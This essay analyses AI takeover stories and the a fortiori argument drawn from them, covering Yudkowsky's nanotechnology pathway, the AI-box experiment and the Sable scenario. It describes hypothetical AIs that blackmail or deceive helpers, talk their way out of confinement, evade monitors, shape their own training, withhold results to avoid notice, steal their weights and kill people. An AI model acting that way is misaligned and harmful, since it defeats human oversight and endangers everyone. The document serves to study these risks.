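# AI takeover stories that start from nothing as arguments for AI risk

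## Takeover stories in which the AI starts with almost nothing

In an AI takeover, an artificial intelligence gains control over the future of the world and people can no longer take that control back. This has never happened, so people who study the danger often explain it with a story. The stories differ widely in what the AI starts with. In some, people have already given it many computers, money to manage and machines to direct. In several of the best known, it takes over starting with only a computer, an internet connection and its own intelligence.

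In a minimal-asset story, the AI starts with little beyond its intelligence, a computer and a channel to the outside world. In a resource-rich story, it starts with many copies of itself, computing power, money, trusted access or machines. The AI's starting assets include only what it controls or may use when the story opens, not everything that exists in the world around it.

The AI in a minimal-asset story is usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including persuasion and planning as well as mathematics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described one way such a system might arise. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own design, each version produces a better one faster than the last did, and within weeks or even hours the result far exceeds human ability. The stories below begin after that point, and their author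 mostly doesn't say how the AI became so capable or what hardware it runs on.

To take over the world, a superintelligence would need a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. Human organisations could hold one too, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies the term to any leading actor that can turn its AI into a lasting global advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) distinguishes superintelligence from a decisive strategic advantage because other AIs, only slightly less intelligent, might be able to resist the front-runner. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could detect AI-related threats, covers the path from superintelligence to decisive strategic advantage in a single sentence, in which the system gathers resources and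 influence until it can confidently overpower humanity, and then makes its attempt. A takeover story has to explain how the AI does this, and there is more to explain when it begins with almost nothing.

### The story of 2008

The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When he announced a draft of the chapter in 2006, he called it the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", his name for AI that reliably does not harm people.

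Yudkowsky tells the story to answer the objection that a fast-thinking AI is no great threat because it has no hands and can act only as fast as the people who carry out its orders. He replies that nothing in physics limits action to the speed of human hands. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly one two-millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that a mind could in principle run a million times faster than a human one, which would fit a year of thinking into 31 seconds. Molecules also interact on timescales far too short for a person to notice, so an AI that could build machinery at that scale could act as fast as it thinks.

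To show what the AI would do in the meantime, Yudkowsky imagines a whole human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its members would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. For the AI, he suggests that the faster arms could be molecular nanotechnology, proposed machinery that builds objects with atomic precision and could copy itself. Whether anyone could build it is disputed. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote to accompany a later book, gives algae as a natural example of tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves.

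In outline, the AI learns to design biological molecules for particular jobs. It emails an order to a commercial laboratory and finds one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or deceive into receiving the delivery and following some instructions. The result is a crude molecular-scale machine, which the AI uses to make a better one, and so on until it has machinery that multiplies without human help. Yudkowsky estimates that this takes about a week after the AI solves the design problem. At a millionfold speed-up, that week would give the AI about 19,000 years to think. After that, events move at the AI's pace, and an AI with the wrong goals no longer needs to bargain with anyone or fight a war.

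Yudkowsky hedges this account more heavily than most retellings do. He opens by warning that every added detail makes a story less probable, although people tend to find detailed stories more convincing. He describes the pathway as one he has thought of, and adds that an AI with millennia to think would presumably find a better one. He is therefore defending the general claim that *some* fast route exists from thought to physical power, and the laboratory order is an illustration. Finding a fault in one step doesn't refute this claim, since the AI could take another path. The claim is also hard to test, because no list of blocked paths would ever be complete.

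In the same chapter, Yudkowsky argues more broadly that starting assets matter less than people suppose. He points out that intelligence produced both guns and money, which people may think it is no match for. Humans began with poor claws, poor teeth and no armour, and invented the things that let them dominate other species. This is good evidence that intelligence can produce assets where there were none. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly it can do so, or about what a single mind can do, because humans worked in large numbers over many thousands of years.

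*Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of ways an AI without a body could affect the world, includes a shorter answer to the objection about hands, which is that if an AI could not change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator. The comparison is fair as far as bodies go, because a dictator acts almost entirely through other people. But a dictator also has a police force and a treasury, and the AI in Yudkowsky's story has neither.

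In 2014, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a post on MIRI's behalf, quoted the pathway as "one classic story" and asked readers for other ways an AI could go from being an "ethereal resident of a computer" to commanding physical resources. It asked especially for routes that ordinary scientists would think plausible within fifteen years and that involved little advanced nanotechnology.

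### The story of 2022

Yudkowsky nevertheless kept the story and used it again in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, will kill everyone (MIRI publishes a later edition online). Point 2 of the list opens with the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system, given "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", will not find it difficult to reach overpowering capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. Such a channel could be any connection that lets a moderate amount of information out into the world.

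The example that follows is the 2008 pathway with fewer steps. The AI gets access to the internet, orders from a firm that makes biological molecules, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to handle the product. The product leads to self-copying machinery, which spreads around the world unnoticed and then kills everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning the least that such an AI could do, not his forecast of what it would do.

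His tone grew more confident in the fourteen years between the two versions. In 2008 he offered one imaginable pathway and said that he did not know the best one. By 2022 he was writing that the AI "will not find it difficult". His one piece of evidence from the intervening years is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes into which proteins fold. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out those shapes without planet-sized supercomputers, and he remarks that one hears this less since AlphaFold 2. The program did bear him out, but only on one part of one step in the pathway.

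Point 3 of the list shows how little access he thinks an AI would need. The AI might have permission to build such machinery, or it might get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to build it. It might take over enough computers to build something more intelligent than itself. Or it might need no internet access at all, only two-way contact with people, if it understood them well enough to steer them.

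### The sealed computer

That case matters because many people's first response to the subject was that nobody would connect such a system to anything. Yudkowsky presents the exchange as a dialogue on a 2002 web page. One speaker proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. The other replies that an AI more intelligent than any human would talk its way out. The first speaker cannot imagine anything it could say that would work, since a person can always say no.

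Yudkowsky turned the disagreement into a game, now known as the AI-box experiment. He played the AI, and someone who held the sceptical view played the gatekeeper. They talked in a private online chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky paid a small sum if the gatekeeper had not let the AI out by the end. He wrote up the rules afterwards and says he had already followed them. The AI's player could not offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words, because the release had to be the gatekeeper's choice. Gatekeepers could refuse for any reason or for none, as long as they kept talking. Both players could reveal the result but not the conversation.

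Nathan Russell played in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July with $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list that the game with McFadzean had lasted about four hours. Retellings tend to make the conditions stricter. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, from September 2025, gives the AI "only two hours", which was the minimum. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games, played after people had begun offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped with three wins in five games. Another player, Tuxedage, reported wins some years later in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

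Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. There are only a few games, nobody outside them knows what argument worked, and in the first two the gatekeepers gave up only $10 or $20 by releasing a fictional AI. He also picked his first opponents because they were certain that no AI could persuade them. The rules left out committees of gatekeepers, an obvious precaution in a real laboratory. On the other hand, only a human was playing the AI. The games are evidence against the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to say no will keep saying it, but they give no usable estimate of how often a real box would fail.

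More recently, Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that the AI need not talk its way out, because its developers will give it access to the outside world. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the short answer "They won't." They agree that an AI under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but argue that it would also be useless, and that nobody builds an AI they can't use.

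### What "nothing" includes

The two stories and the game give the AI slightly different things to start from.

| | 2008 story | 2022 story | AI-box experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | Far faster than a human one | Far more intelligent than a human one | A human player stands in for a superintelligence |
| Channel | Email and the internet | The internet, perhaps without permission | Text chat with one gatekeeper |
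| Human help | Someone whom the AI pays, blackmails or deceives | Someone whom the AI bribes or persuades, and who does not know what it is | The gatekeeper, who must agree to release it |
| Money | Source unstated | Source unstated | No real money to offer |
| Missing | Body, robots, laboratory, weapons, official position | The same | The same, and the internet |

The bottom row gives these stories their reputation, but the AI lacks those things only as starting assets, and the world around it is full of them. People built its computer and keep the electricity on. If the AI really thinks a million times faster than a person, the computer is also no ordinary one. The AI can draw on humanity's written knowledge. Firms will make molecules to order for a customer they have never met, and couriers will deliver them. Yudkowsky noted that in 2008 some laboratories already boasted of a 72-hour turnaround;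 without it, the week in his story would be much longer. The AI can also use payment systems and find people who will do an odd job for a stranger without asking what it is for. Neither story explains where the money comes from, though people do earn and steal money online without showing their faces. The AI also has a week or more in which nobody notices it and switches it off.

In *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that takes AI risk seriously, the blogger José Luis Ricón asks what an AGI, which he pictures as a small data centre, could do in the middle of the Amazon jungle. He thinks it could do nothing of interest there, and that it might also be severely constrained in 17th-century London. In his account, the risk comes from putting the AI into a connected society, where strangers can rent computing power more or less anonymously and where people know one another through screens, so that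 a program can pass for a person by imitating a face or a voice.

Of his two examples, London is the more informative. A data centre in the jungle has no electricity and nobody to talk to, so its failure is no surprise. London had merchants, printers, skilled craftsmen and plenty of people who would take a bribe. But even if someone kept the machine running and it could charm everyone who came near it, it would have no laboratory to order from, no network to spread through and no second computer to copy itself to. It might teach its hosts to build these, but that would take many people years of visible work, and the speed of its thinking would hardly shorten it. The objection about slow hands, which Yudkowsky set out to answer, would be fairly strong there, because his answer works in the present only when other people have already built most of what the AI needs.

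A commenter on MIRI's 2014 request made a related point with a parody. In it, an AI in 1920 earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human clerk can compete, so the AI ends up doing the calculations for every large company and takes over the world. The commenter argued that any technology advanced enough to run the AI would also give everyone else the tools that make it look so powerful, as spreadsheets did for arithmetic. AlphaFold 2 fits this argument rather well. Takeover stories once imagined a superintelligence predicting the shapes of proteins, and laboratories now do this with a narrow program.

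Richer surroundings can therefore work against the AI as well as for it. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that what counts as such an advantage depends on the situation, and that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI that arrives now finds far more to rent, buy and break into than one in Ricón's London would, but its opponents can use the same things.

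## How the a fortiori argument works

People who tell minimal-asset stories often use them to make an a fortiori ("from the stronger") argument, which holds that what is true in a harder case is all the more true in an easier one. They reason that if an AI could take over the world with one computer and an internet connection, it could surely do so with the far greater advantages an AI company gives its systems, such as a data centre, a budget and its owners' trust.

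Lawyers often argue this way. D'Almeida (2017), in *Arguing a fortiori*, starts from an everyday example: a man doesn't touch cider, so he will certainly refuse whisky. This doesn't follow as stated, because a person can refuse cider and accept whisky. The unstated premises are that the man refuses any drink above a certain strength, that cider is above it, and that whisky is stronger than cider. With those premises added, the conclusion follows logically. The speaker in *LFE #3*, a short lecture from the University of Belgrade Faculty of Law, denies that a fortiori arguments are logically valid. That is true of the cider argument as first stated, but not once the missing premises are added.

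An a fortiori argument requires very little knowledge. Someone making one needn't know how strong whisky is, or exactly what the man's limit is, as long as they know that cider is over the limit and whisky is stronger. This makes the form attractive for arguments about AI, since nobody knows how much money or computing power a takeover would require.

It also makes it easy to rank things on the wrong scale. If the man refuses cider because it comes from fruit, the strength of whisky is irrelevant. D'Almeida describes an insurance case about drums of gasoline in a ship's cargo. Much of the evidence suggested that whatever made the drums dangerous on an iron ship made them more dangerous still on a wooden one. The Court of Appeal disagreed. A wooden ship is worse in a fire, but the relevant comparison was how much the gasoline *added* to the risk of losing the ship in a fire. It added less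 on a wooden ship, which would probably burn to destruction before the flames reached the drums. Someone who ranks AIs by how much they own could make a similar mistake, because the argument is about how likely they are to win.

### The three premises

Written out in full, the argument about AI concerns systems of some fixed capability, *c*:

1. An AI of capability *c* would win from minimal starting assets.
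2. Other things equal, more starting assets never lower an AI's chance of winning.
3. Real AIs of capability *c* will have more than minimal starting assets.

Therefore, real AIs of capability *c* would win.

Here, saying that an AI would "win" means that it would take over the world if it tried. The argument provides no evidence about whether an AI would want to try.

The assumption that more assets never hurt is known as monotonicity. It connects what the AI owns to how likely it is to win, playing the same role as the man's dislike of strong drink. If it is false, an AI might win from nothing but lose when it runs on a company's computers, perhaps because the company watches those computers closely.

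In conversation, people usually tell the story, which supports the first premise, and leave the other two premises unstated. D'Almeida says such omissions can make a fortiori arguments much stronger rhetorically but harder to assess. A listener wondering whether a laboratory would fill the AI's order may never ask whether a richer AI would attract more supervision.

The AI's capability also has to stay the same throughout the argument. The AI in Yudkowsky's stories of 2008 and 2022 is a superintelligence, so the stories can support at most a conclusion about superintelligences that have money and access. Extending that conclusion to a system that a company is selling requires separate evidence that the system is as capable as the AI in the story.

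### What follows for probabilities

Few people are certain that an AI would win from nothing, so the argument is more useful as a statement about probabilities. For two AIs of the same capability that both try to take over, monotonicity gives:

P(win with resources) ≥ P(win from nothing)

A reader who puts the chance of winning from nothing at 5% must therefore put the chance of winning with resources at 5% or more. The argument sets only this lower bound, so it gives no reason to choose between estimates of 6% and 90%.

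How much a reader learns from the inequality depends on the number they start with. Someone who starts at 95% can conclude that the true figure lies between 95% and 100%, but someone who starts at 0.1% learns only that it lies between 0.1% and 100%. The argument is therefore most informative for people who already believe the story. A reader who finds the story absurd would need some other reason to worry about an AI with resources.

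Doubts about monotonicity also weaken the floor, which makes a low floor fragile as well as uninformative. Suppose a reader sees a 10% chance that the extra assets would turn a win into a defeat. If this chance is independent of whether the AI could have won from nothing, a 5% floor drops to 4.5%. But the extra assets might cause defeat in all the cases where the AI would otherwise have won, which would leave no floor. For a reader who began at 95%, the same doubt can lower the floor no further than 85%.

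These figures all assume that the AI exists and attempts a takeover, so they are not the overall chance of one. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that both conditions hold, and at least a 5% chance that the attempt would then succeed, their overall chance of takeover is at least 1%.

### An example with three thresholds

A capability threshold is the lowest capability at which an AI with given starting assets would win. Suppose, on an invented scale from 1 to 10, the threshold is 9 for an AI that starts from nothing, 6 for one that has a company's computers, and 4 for one already at work throughout the economy.

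| AI's capability | From nothing | With a company's computers | Widely deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| 4 to 5 | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| 6 to 8 | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| 9 to 10 | Wins | Wins | Wins |

Even if every detail of a minimal-asset story is right, it covers only the bottom row. An AI at level 9 or 10 can win from nothing, so by monotonicity it can win from any of the three starts. The story doesn't show what a level-6 AI could do inside a company. The level-6 AI wins in this example because of the thresholds chosen for the example. If all three thresholds were 9, the story would still be true, but the level-6 AI would lose.

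The middle rows matter because AI becomes more capable over time. If its capability rises one level at a time on this scale, widely deployed AI becomes dangerous five levels before AI that starts from nothing does. A government that used the story to judge when the danger begins would not expect it until level 9.

*Why did you pick this setup?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes something close to the right-hand column. In this version, AI improves gradually and spreads through more and more of the economy. It often pursues goals slightly different from the ones people gave it, and people patch the problems as they come up. Then, one ordinary day, the AIs become able to cut humanity out if they act together. People may have handed over so much of the economy that the AIs could do this without having become much more intelligent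 that week.

The same example shows how far a lower bound can be from the true figure. A reader who has no idea how capable some future AI will be, and treats all ten levels as equally likely, should give that AI a 20% chance of winning from nothing, 50% with a company's computers and 70% if it is widely deployed. The 20% is a correct lower bound on the other two figures, but as an estimate of them it is too low by 30 and 50 percentage points.

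### Running the argument backwards

An AI that could not win from nothing might still be able to win, as is true of every AI between levels 4 and 8 in the table, so the argument does not work in reverse. d'Almeida shows in general terms that if one thing falls short of a threshold, another that ranks higher may or may not reach it, just as a man who drinks cider may still refuse whisky.

A sceptic can make a valid a fortiori argument, but it has to start with an AI that has many resources. If an AI would lose even with a company's computers, plenty of money and trusted access, then by monotonicity it would also lose with nothing. Someone who wants to show that an AI is safe should therefore argue about the most generous start that people are likely to give it, rather than one like Ricón's data centre in the Amazon jungle.

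Refuting the minimal-asset story should still lower a reader's estimate of the risk a little. Suppose the reader who treated all ten levels as equally likely learns that the AI could not win from nothing, which rules out levels 9 and 10. Three of the eight remaining levels are high enough to win with a company's computers, so the chance that the AI could do so falls from 50% to 37.5%. The chance that a widely deployed AI could win falls from 70% to 62.5%.

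### What kind of claim a story makes

People often argue about whether a takeover story is realistic without agreeing on what its author meant it to show. The same story can be used as a forecast, a possibility proof, a lower bound or a worst case, and an objection that succeeds against one use may not matter for another.

| Role | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Events will probably go roughly like this | A good reason to expect something else |
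| Possibility proof | At least one route to takeover exists | A step on this route that cannot work |
| Lower bound | The AI would do at least this well | A good reason to think it might do worse |
| Worst case | Nothing worse than this could happen | A worse possibility |

The first premise of the a fortiori argument is that an AI of capability *c* *would* win from minimal assets. A possibility proof is too weak to support this premise, because it shows only that the AI *could* win. Similarly, a burglar could guess a safe's combination on the first try, but that doesn't make safes useless. To support the premise, the storyteller has to show that the route in the story is reliable, or that the AI has so many routes that one of them is almost sure to work. The storyteller doesn't have to forecast what would actually happen, so it is no objection that real events would unfold differently.

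Minimal-asset stories give the AI a worst-case start, with no money, no robots and no official position. If a hostile superintelligence has to exist, people could hardly ask for better starting conditions. The stories can look like worst cases for humanity because they tend to end with everyone dead, but an engineer planning for humanity's worst case would also give the same superintelligence a data centre and trusted access.

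### Two senses of "lower bound"

When Yudkowsky calls his 2022 pathway a "lower-bound model", he appears to mean that a superintelligence could devise at least this weapon, not that the pathway starts from the least an AI could have and still win. Just before he uses the phrase in MIRI's edition, he refers to detailed analysis of "physically attainable lower bounds" on what nanotechnology could do. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique of the pathway, also treats the "lower bound" as a method the AI might choose.

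Yudkowsky doesn't set a minimum for starting assets in this pathway, since he also allows for an AI with no internet access. He doesn't set a minimum for capability either, because he writes of a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" without saying how high. This is like leaving the number 9 blank in the example above. His claim may well be true of some level of capability, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular AI has reached that level.

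Yudkowsky and Soares argue from a lower bound again in the page on nanotechnology that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that living cells, their example of tiny self-copying factories, set only a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution is a clumsy designer and protein is a weak building material. They take a similar calculation from a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked out that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust a two-hundredth of an inch wide if each bit of information took up 100 atoms. Feynman knew this figure was conservative, because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit.

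Feynman was right about what physics allows, but engineers still haven't matched his speck after more than sixty years, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own count. The storage element of a modern two-terabyte memory card is almost five times as wide and holds one fifty-seventh as much. A takeover story needs a bound on what the AI will manage before people notice and stop it, which is different from a bound on what physics allows. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than a person and to close such gaps quickly. But that is an additional claim, and the example of living cells doesn't support it.

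Nanotechnology is an odd choice for a lower bound on what an AI could do. A lower bound should rest on the safest assumption available, and nobody has built the machinery this pathway requires. Theft, fraud and infectious disease already exist, so they would make a more modest and more secure lower bound.

### Sable, an AI with a handicap

The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies much more on these humbler means. In it, a fictional company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. After training Sable, Galvanic runs it on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a person would take fourteen thousand years to think that much, even if each of Sable's steps were worth only one word (quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds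 It, Everyone Dies*).

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* outlines the rest of the plot. Sable has no direct internet access and spends most of the night improving how it thinks. After an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring can no longer reliably detect thoughts of escape. The company will train Sable further on the thinking behind its successful answers, so Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving some of the problems, and the training fixes those thoughts in every later copy. It holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven when the book came out, because solving it would attract attention.

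Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies begin to coordinate. They steal the file containing the model and set up an unsupervised copy on 2,000 GPUs, which they get through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. Over the following months Sable earns and steals money, befriends isolated people and sabotages rival AI projects. It designs a virus that gives people cancer, and robots take over the work of those who die. Sable does not understand itself well enough to become a superintelligence until three years after leaving the laboratory. It then takes about a week to develop its first molecular factories, which therefore appear near the end of this story rather than near the start, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 story.

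Sable therefore starts with much more than a minimal-asset AI would. Before it has done anything wrong, it can use 200,000 GPUs inside a well-equipped company. It is also less capable than the AI in the earlier stories, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they deliberately kept it relatively unintelligent for as long as possible. In the example with three thresholds, Sable is more like the level-6 AI inside a company than the level-9 AI that starts from nothing.

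Sable's main handicap is Galvanic's caution. The company has trained it not to escape, using half a dozen techniques that worked on earlier models. It also has other AIs supervise Sable and sets "honeypots", fake opportunities to misbehave that are meant to catch an AI that would take a real one. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, another companion page, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they made the company careful "to provide a challenge to Sable". If Galvanic had taken no precautions, readers might have thought that the AI won only because Yudkowsky and Soares were cynical about AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be markedly more reckless than Galvanic, and argue that those companies are the ones that matter, since one is enough to build a superintelligence.

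This is also an a fortiori argument, but it rests on how careful the company is rather than on what assets the AI has. If Sable can beat Galvanic, which is fairly careful, it can presumably beat a careless company. The argument doesn't show that Sable could beat a company much more careful than Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, where they write that a company willing to back off at the first few warnings could avoid being the one that kills everyone. They say they could have written about a more cautious company, but the story would have needed an even smarter AI, further in the future, and would have been harder to write.

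The argument also depends on Galvanic being as careful as it is meant to be. Kraus (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, arguing that the company does no real safety testing.

The story's slow pace is also deliberate. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They could have written that Galvanic simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and gone almost straight to the superintelligence. They consider this entirely plausible, but thought it would *feel* less so to a reader. A slow takeover gives people more chances to notice and respond, which makes the AI's task harder in one respect. But because Yudkowsky and Soares chose the pace partly for its effect on readers, Sable's three years don't indicate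 how long a real takeover would take.

Yudkowsky and Soares state in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about added detail applies here, since ten independent choices that are each 80% likely to be right have only about an 11% chance of all being right. They do predict the ending. SuperSummary reports that they compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, whose moves a human opponent can't foresee but whose victory is easy to predict. The list of companion pages on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describes the ending as their best guess at what is physically possible.

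A single story can't show that most paths lead to the same outcome. The authors acknowledge in the page on their choice of setup that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, and say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. The Sable story therefore only illustrates the claim that an AI *would* win.

The video series AI in Context makes Sable's task harder in another way in its 40-minute retelling of the story. It leaves Sable inside its well-equipped company but takes away some of its abilities. The video's Sable reasons in text, as current models do, and runs as many separate copies, whereas the book's Sable thinks in long lists of numbers and works as one mind across all its chips. AI in Context's point is that a risky scenario may not require a major breakthrough in how AI works, only more capable versions of existing technology. If that is right,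 the change extends the argument to AIs that would arrive sooner, which taking away an AI's money and computers could not do.

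## First premise: an AI could win from almost nothing

A storyteller can easily make the first premise plausible by imagining a more capable AI, but the argument then applies to fewer real systems. The argument's strength therefore depends mostly on how capable an AI must be to win from almost nothing.

The fewer assets the AI has, the more capability the storyteller must assume, as in the example with three thresholds. A company with fifty chemists can repeat a failed experiment until it works, but an AI with one hired helper and a little stolen money may get only a few attempts, so it must already know most of what further experiments would have taught it. In a story that starts from almost nothing, thinking has to replace experiments, labour and factories, and people who reject the story usually doubt that it can.

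### What the AI needs after it wins

In Yudkowsky's 2022 story, everyone on Earth dies at the same moment. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, points out that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would soon stop working, because people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. GPUs last only about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage depends on a few firms, whose engineers have never written down much of what they know.

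The AI could try to learn all this, but it couldn't be sure of its skills without testing them. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making its own chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade the people with the right skills to keep working, but there are a great many of them, in many countries. If the AI wouldn't mind destroying itself, it probably lacks the long-term goals that were supposed to give it a reason to kill everyone.

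One commenter objected that the post overstates these difficulties because its author never tries to solve them from the AI's side. The objection seems partly right. An AI that needed only a few thousand chips might run for years on the data centres and solar panels that people left behind, while a few robots built more. But it would be risking its existence on skills it had never tested, when it could wait instead.

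A self-sufficient AI could maintain and extend its hardware, power and factories without human labour. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when it will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

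Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not yet very useful because the AI controlling them is poor, and AI companies are improving that quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is the bigger obstacle, because the robots have clumsy hands and need frequent repairs. He describes a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunches well six years ago. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Even if a humanoid prototype could do everything a person can, he would expect it to take another ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable copies.

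They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

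Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She wants someone to track this number as it falls, because an AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit enough of them. Lee doubts the number will get that low soon, because if the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the job that the robots can't.

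In a later post, Planned Obsolescence separates AI research from the production of AI, which includes chips, factories and power plants. Cotra thinks AIs are very close to being able to do AI research without people, even if slowly, and may already be able to. She expects them to outdo human researchers a few years later, and to manage physical production only after that. If she is right, there will be a period when AIs are better than people at research but would still lose their electricity if people died. An AI that started from nothing during that period would have to wait until AIs could manage physical production, or find a shortcut.

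An AI would need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, but extinction is only one form of takeover. The Sociable reports that a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to threaten humanity with extinction. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an attacker can take control long before killing everyone, and gives the example of a Dutch surrender after, by its count, 1,150 deaths in a population of nine million. An AI that took control this way would still need people to work for it, though it could replace them later. Until then, it would have to keep millions of people obedient, which is hard to do from one computer.

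This is why the stories rely on nanotechnology. Ordinary robots and factories could make an AI self-sufficient, but they would take years to build, and people would notice. Machinery that copies itself using sunlight and air could start in a single test tube, spread quickly and unseen, and then build whatever the AI needed, including new computers. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, an essay on the difficulty of building such machinery, accepts that an AI may have easier ways to kill everyone, such as a pandemic, but argues that most of them would leave the AI unable to make more chips or generate power. If nanotechnology is slow or impossible, the AI may still be very dangerous, but it loses its quickest way to stop depending on people.

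### The case that nanotechnology is far off

The physicist who blogs as titotal works on computer simulations at this scale and made the most detailed case against the pathway in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The engineer Eric Drexler set out the original idea in a 1991 thesis, which proposed factories with molecular belts, gears and arms that would assemble products molecule by molecule. Researchers have mainly pursued mechanosynthesis, in which a tool pushes a reactive molecule against a surface so that a chemical bond forms exactly where the operator wants it.

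Friction doesn't work on single atoms the way it does on bricks, so a tool can't simply grip an atom and then let go. titotal compares the job to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing the hand away. The brick may come away with the hand. In one early simulation of a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. In a later simulation by the same research programme, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also suggested that two tools would stick together if they touched.

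In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a project to turn such designs into a working nanofactory, and planned to have a commercial one by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory. The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond surfaces and obtained only a few blurry images before switching to silicon. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed, wrongly, that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. titotal concluded that, at the 2023 rate of research, it was at least sixty years away, if it was possible at all.

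A superintelligence wouldn't work at the 2023 rate, so the argument depends more on what would slow it down. titotal thinks experiments would. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, so researchers use approximations and have to check them in a laboratory. If the AI hires people for the laboratory work, it has to wait for them to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong. It could use an automated laboratory instead, but people would have to build it first.

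*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time because the chips on it behave very predictably. Nobody has such parts for nanomachines. Somebody would have to make them, watch them fail and report the details, because unrelated experiments wouldn't supply the missing data. A commenter added that an AI newly escaped onto the internet would be short of the computing power to design nanotechnology through simulations, and would need nanotechnology to get more computers.

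Experimenters have made progress since 2023. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, describe placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp tip moves over a flat surface. In this experiment, a flat silicon chip moves over tall molecules that stand on the surface below, each carrying two carbon atoms. The operator presses the chip against one molecule and pulls it away, leaving the carbon on the chip. The team drew an X with nine pairs and attached new pairs to earlier ones to make chains of four atoms.

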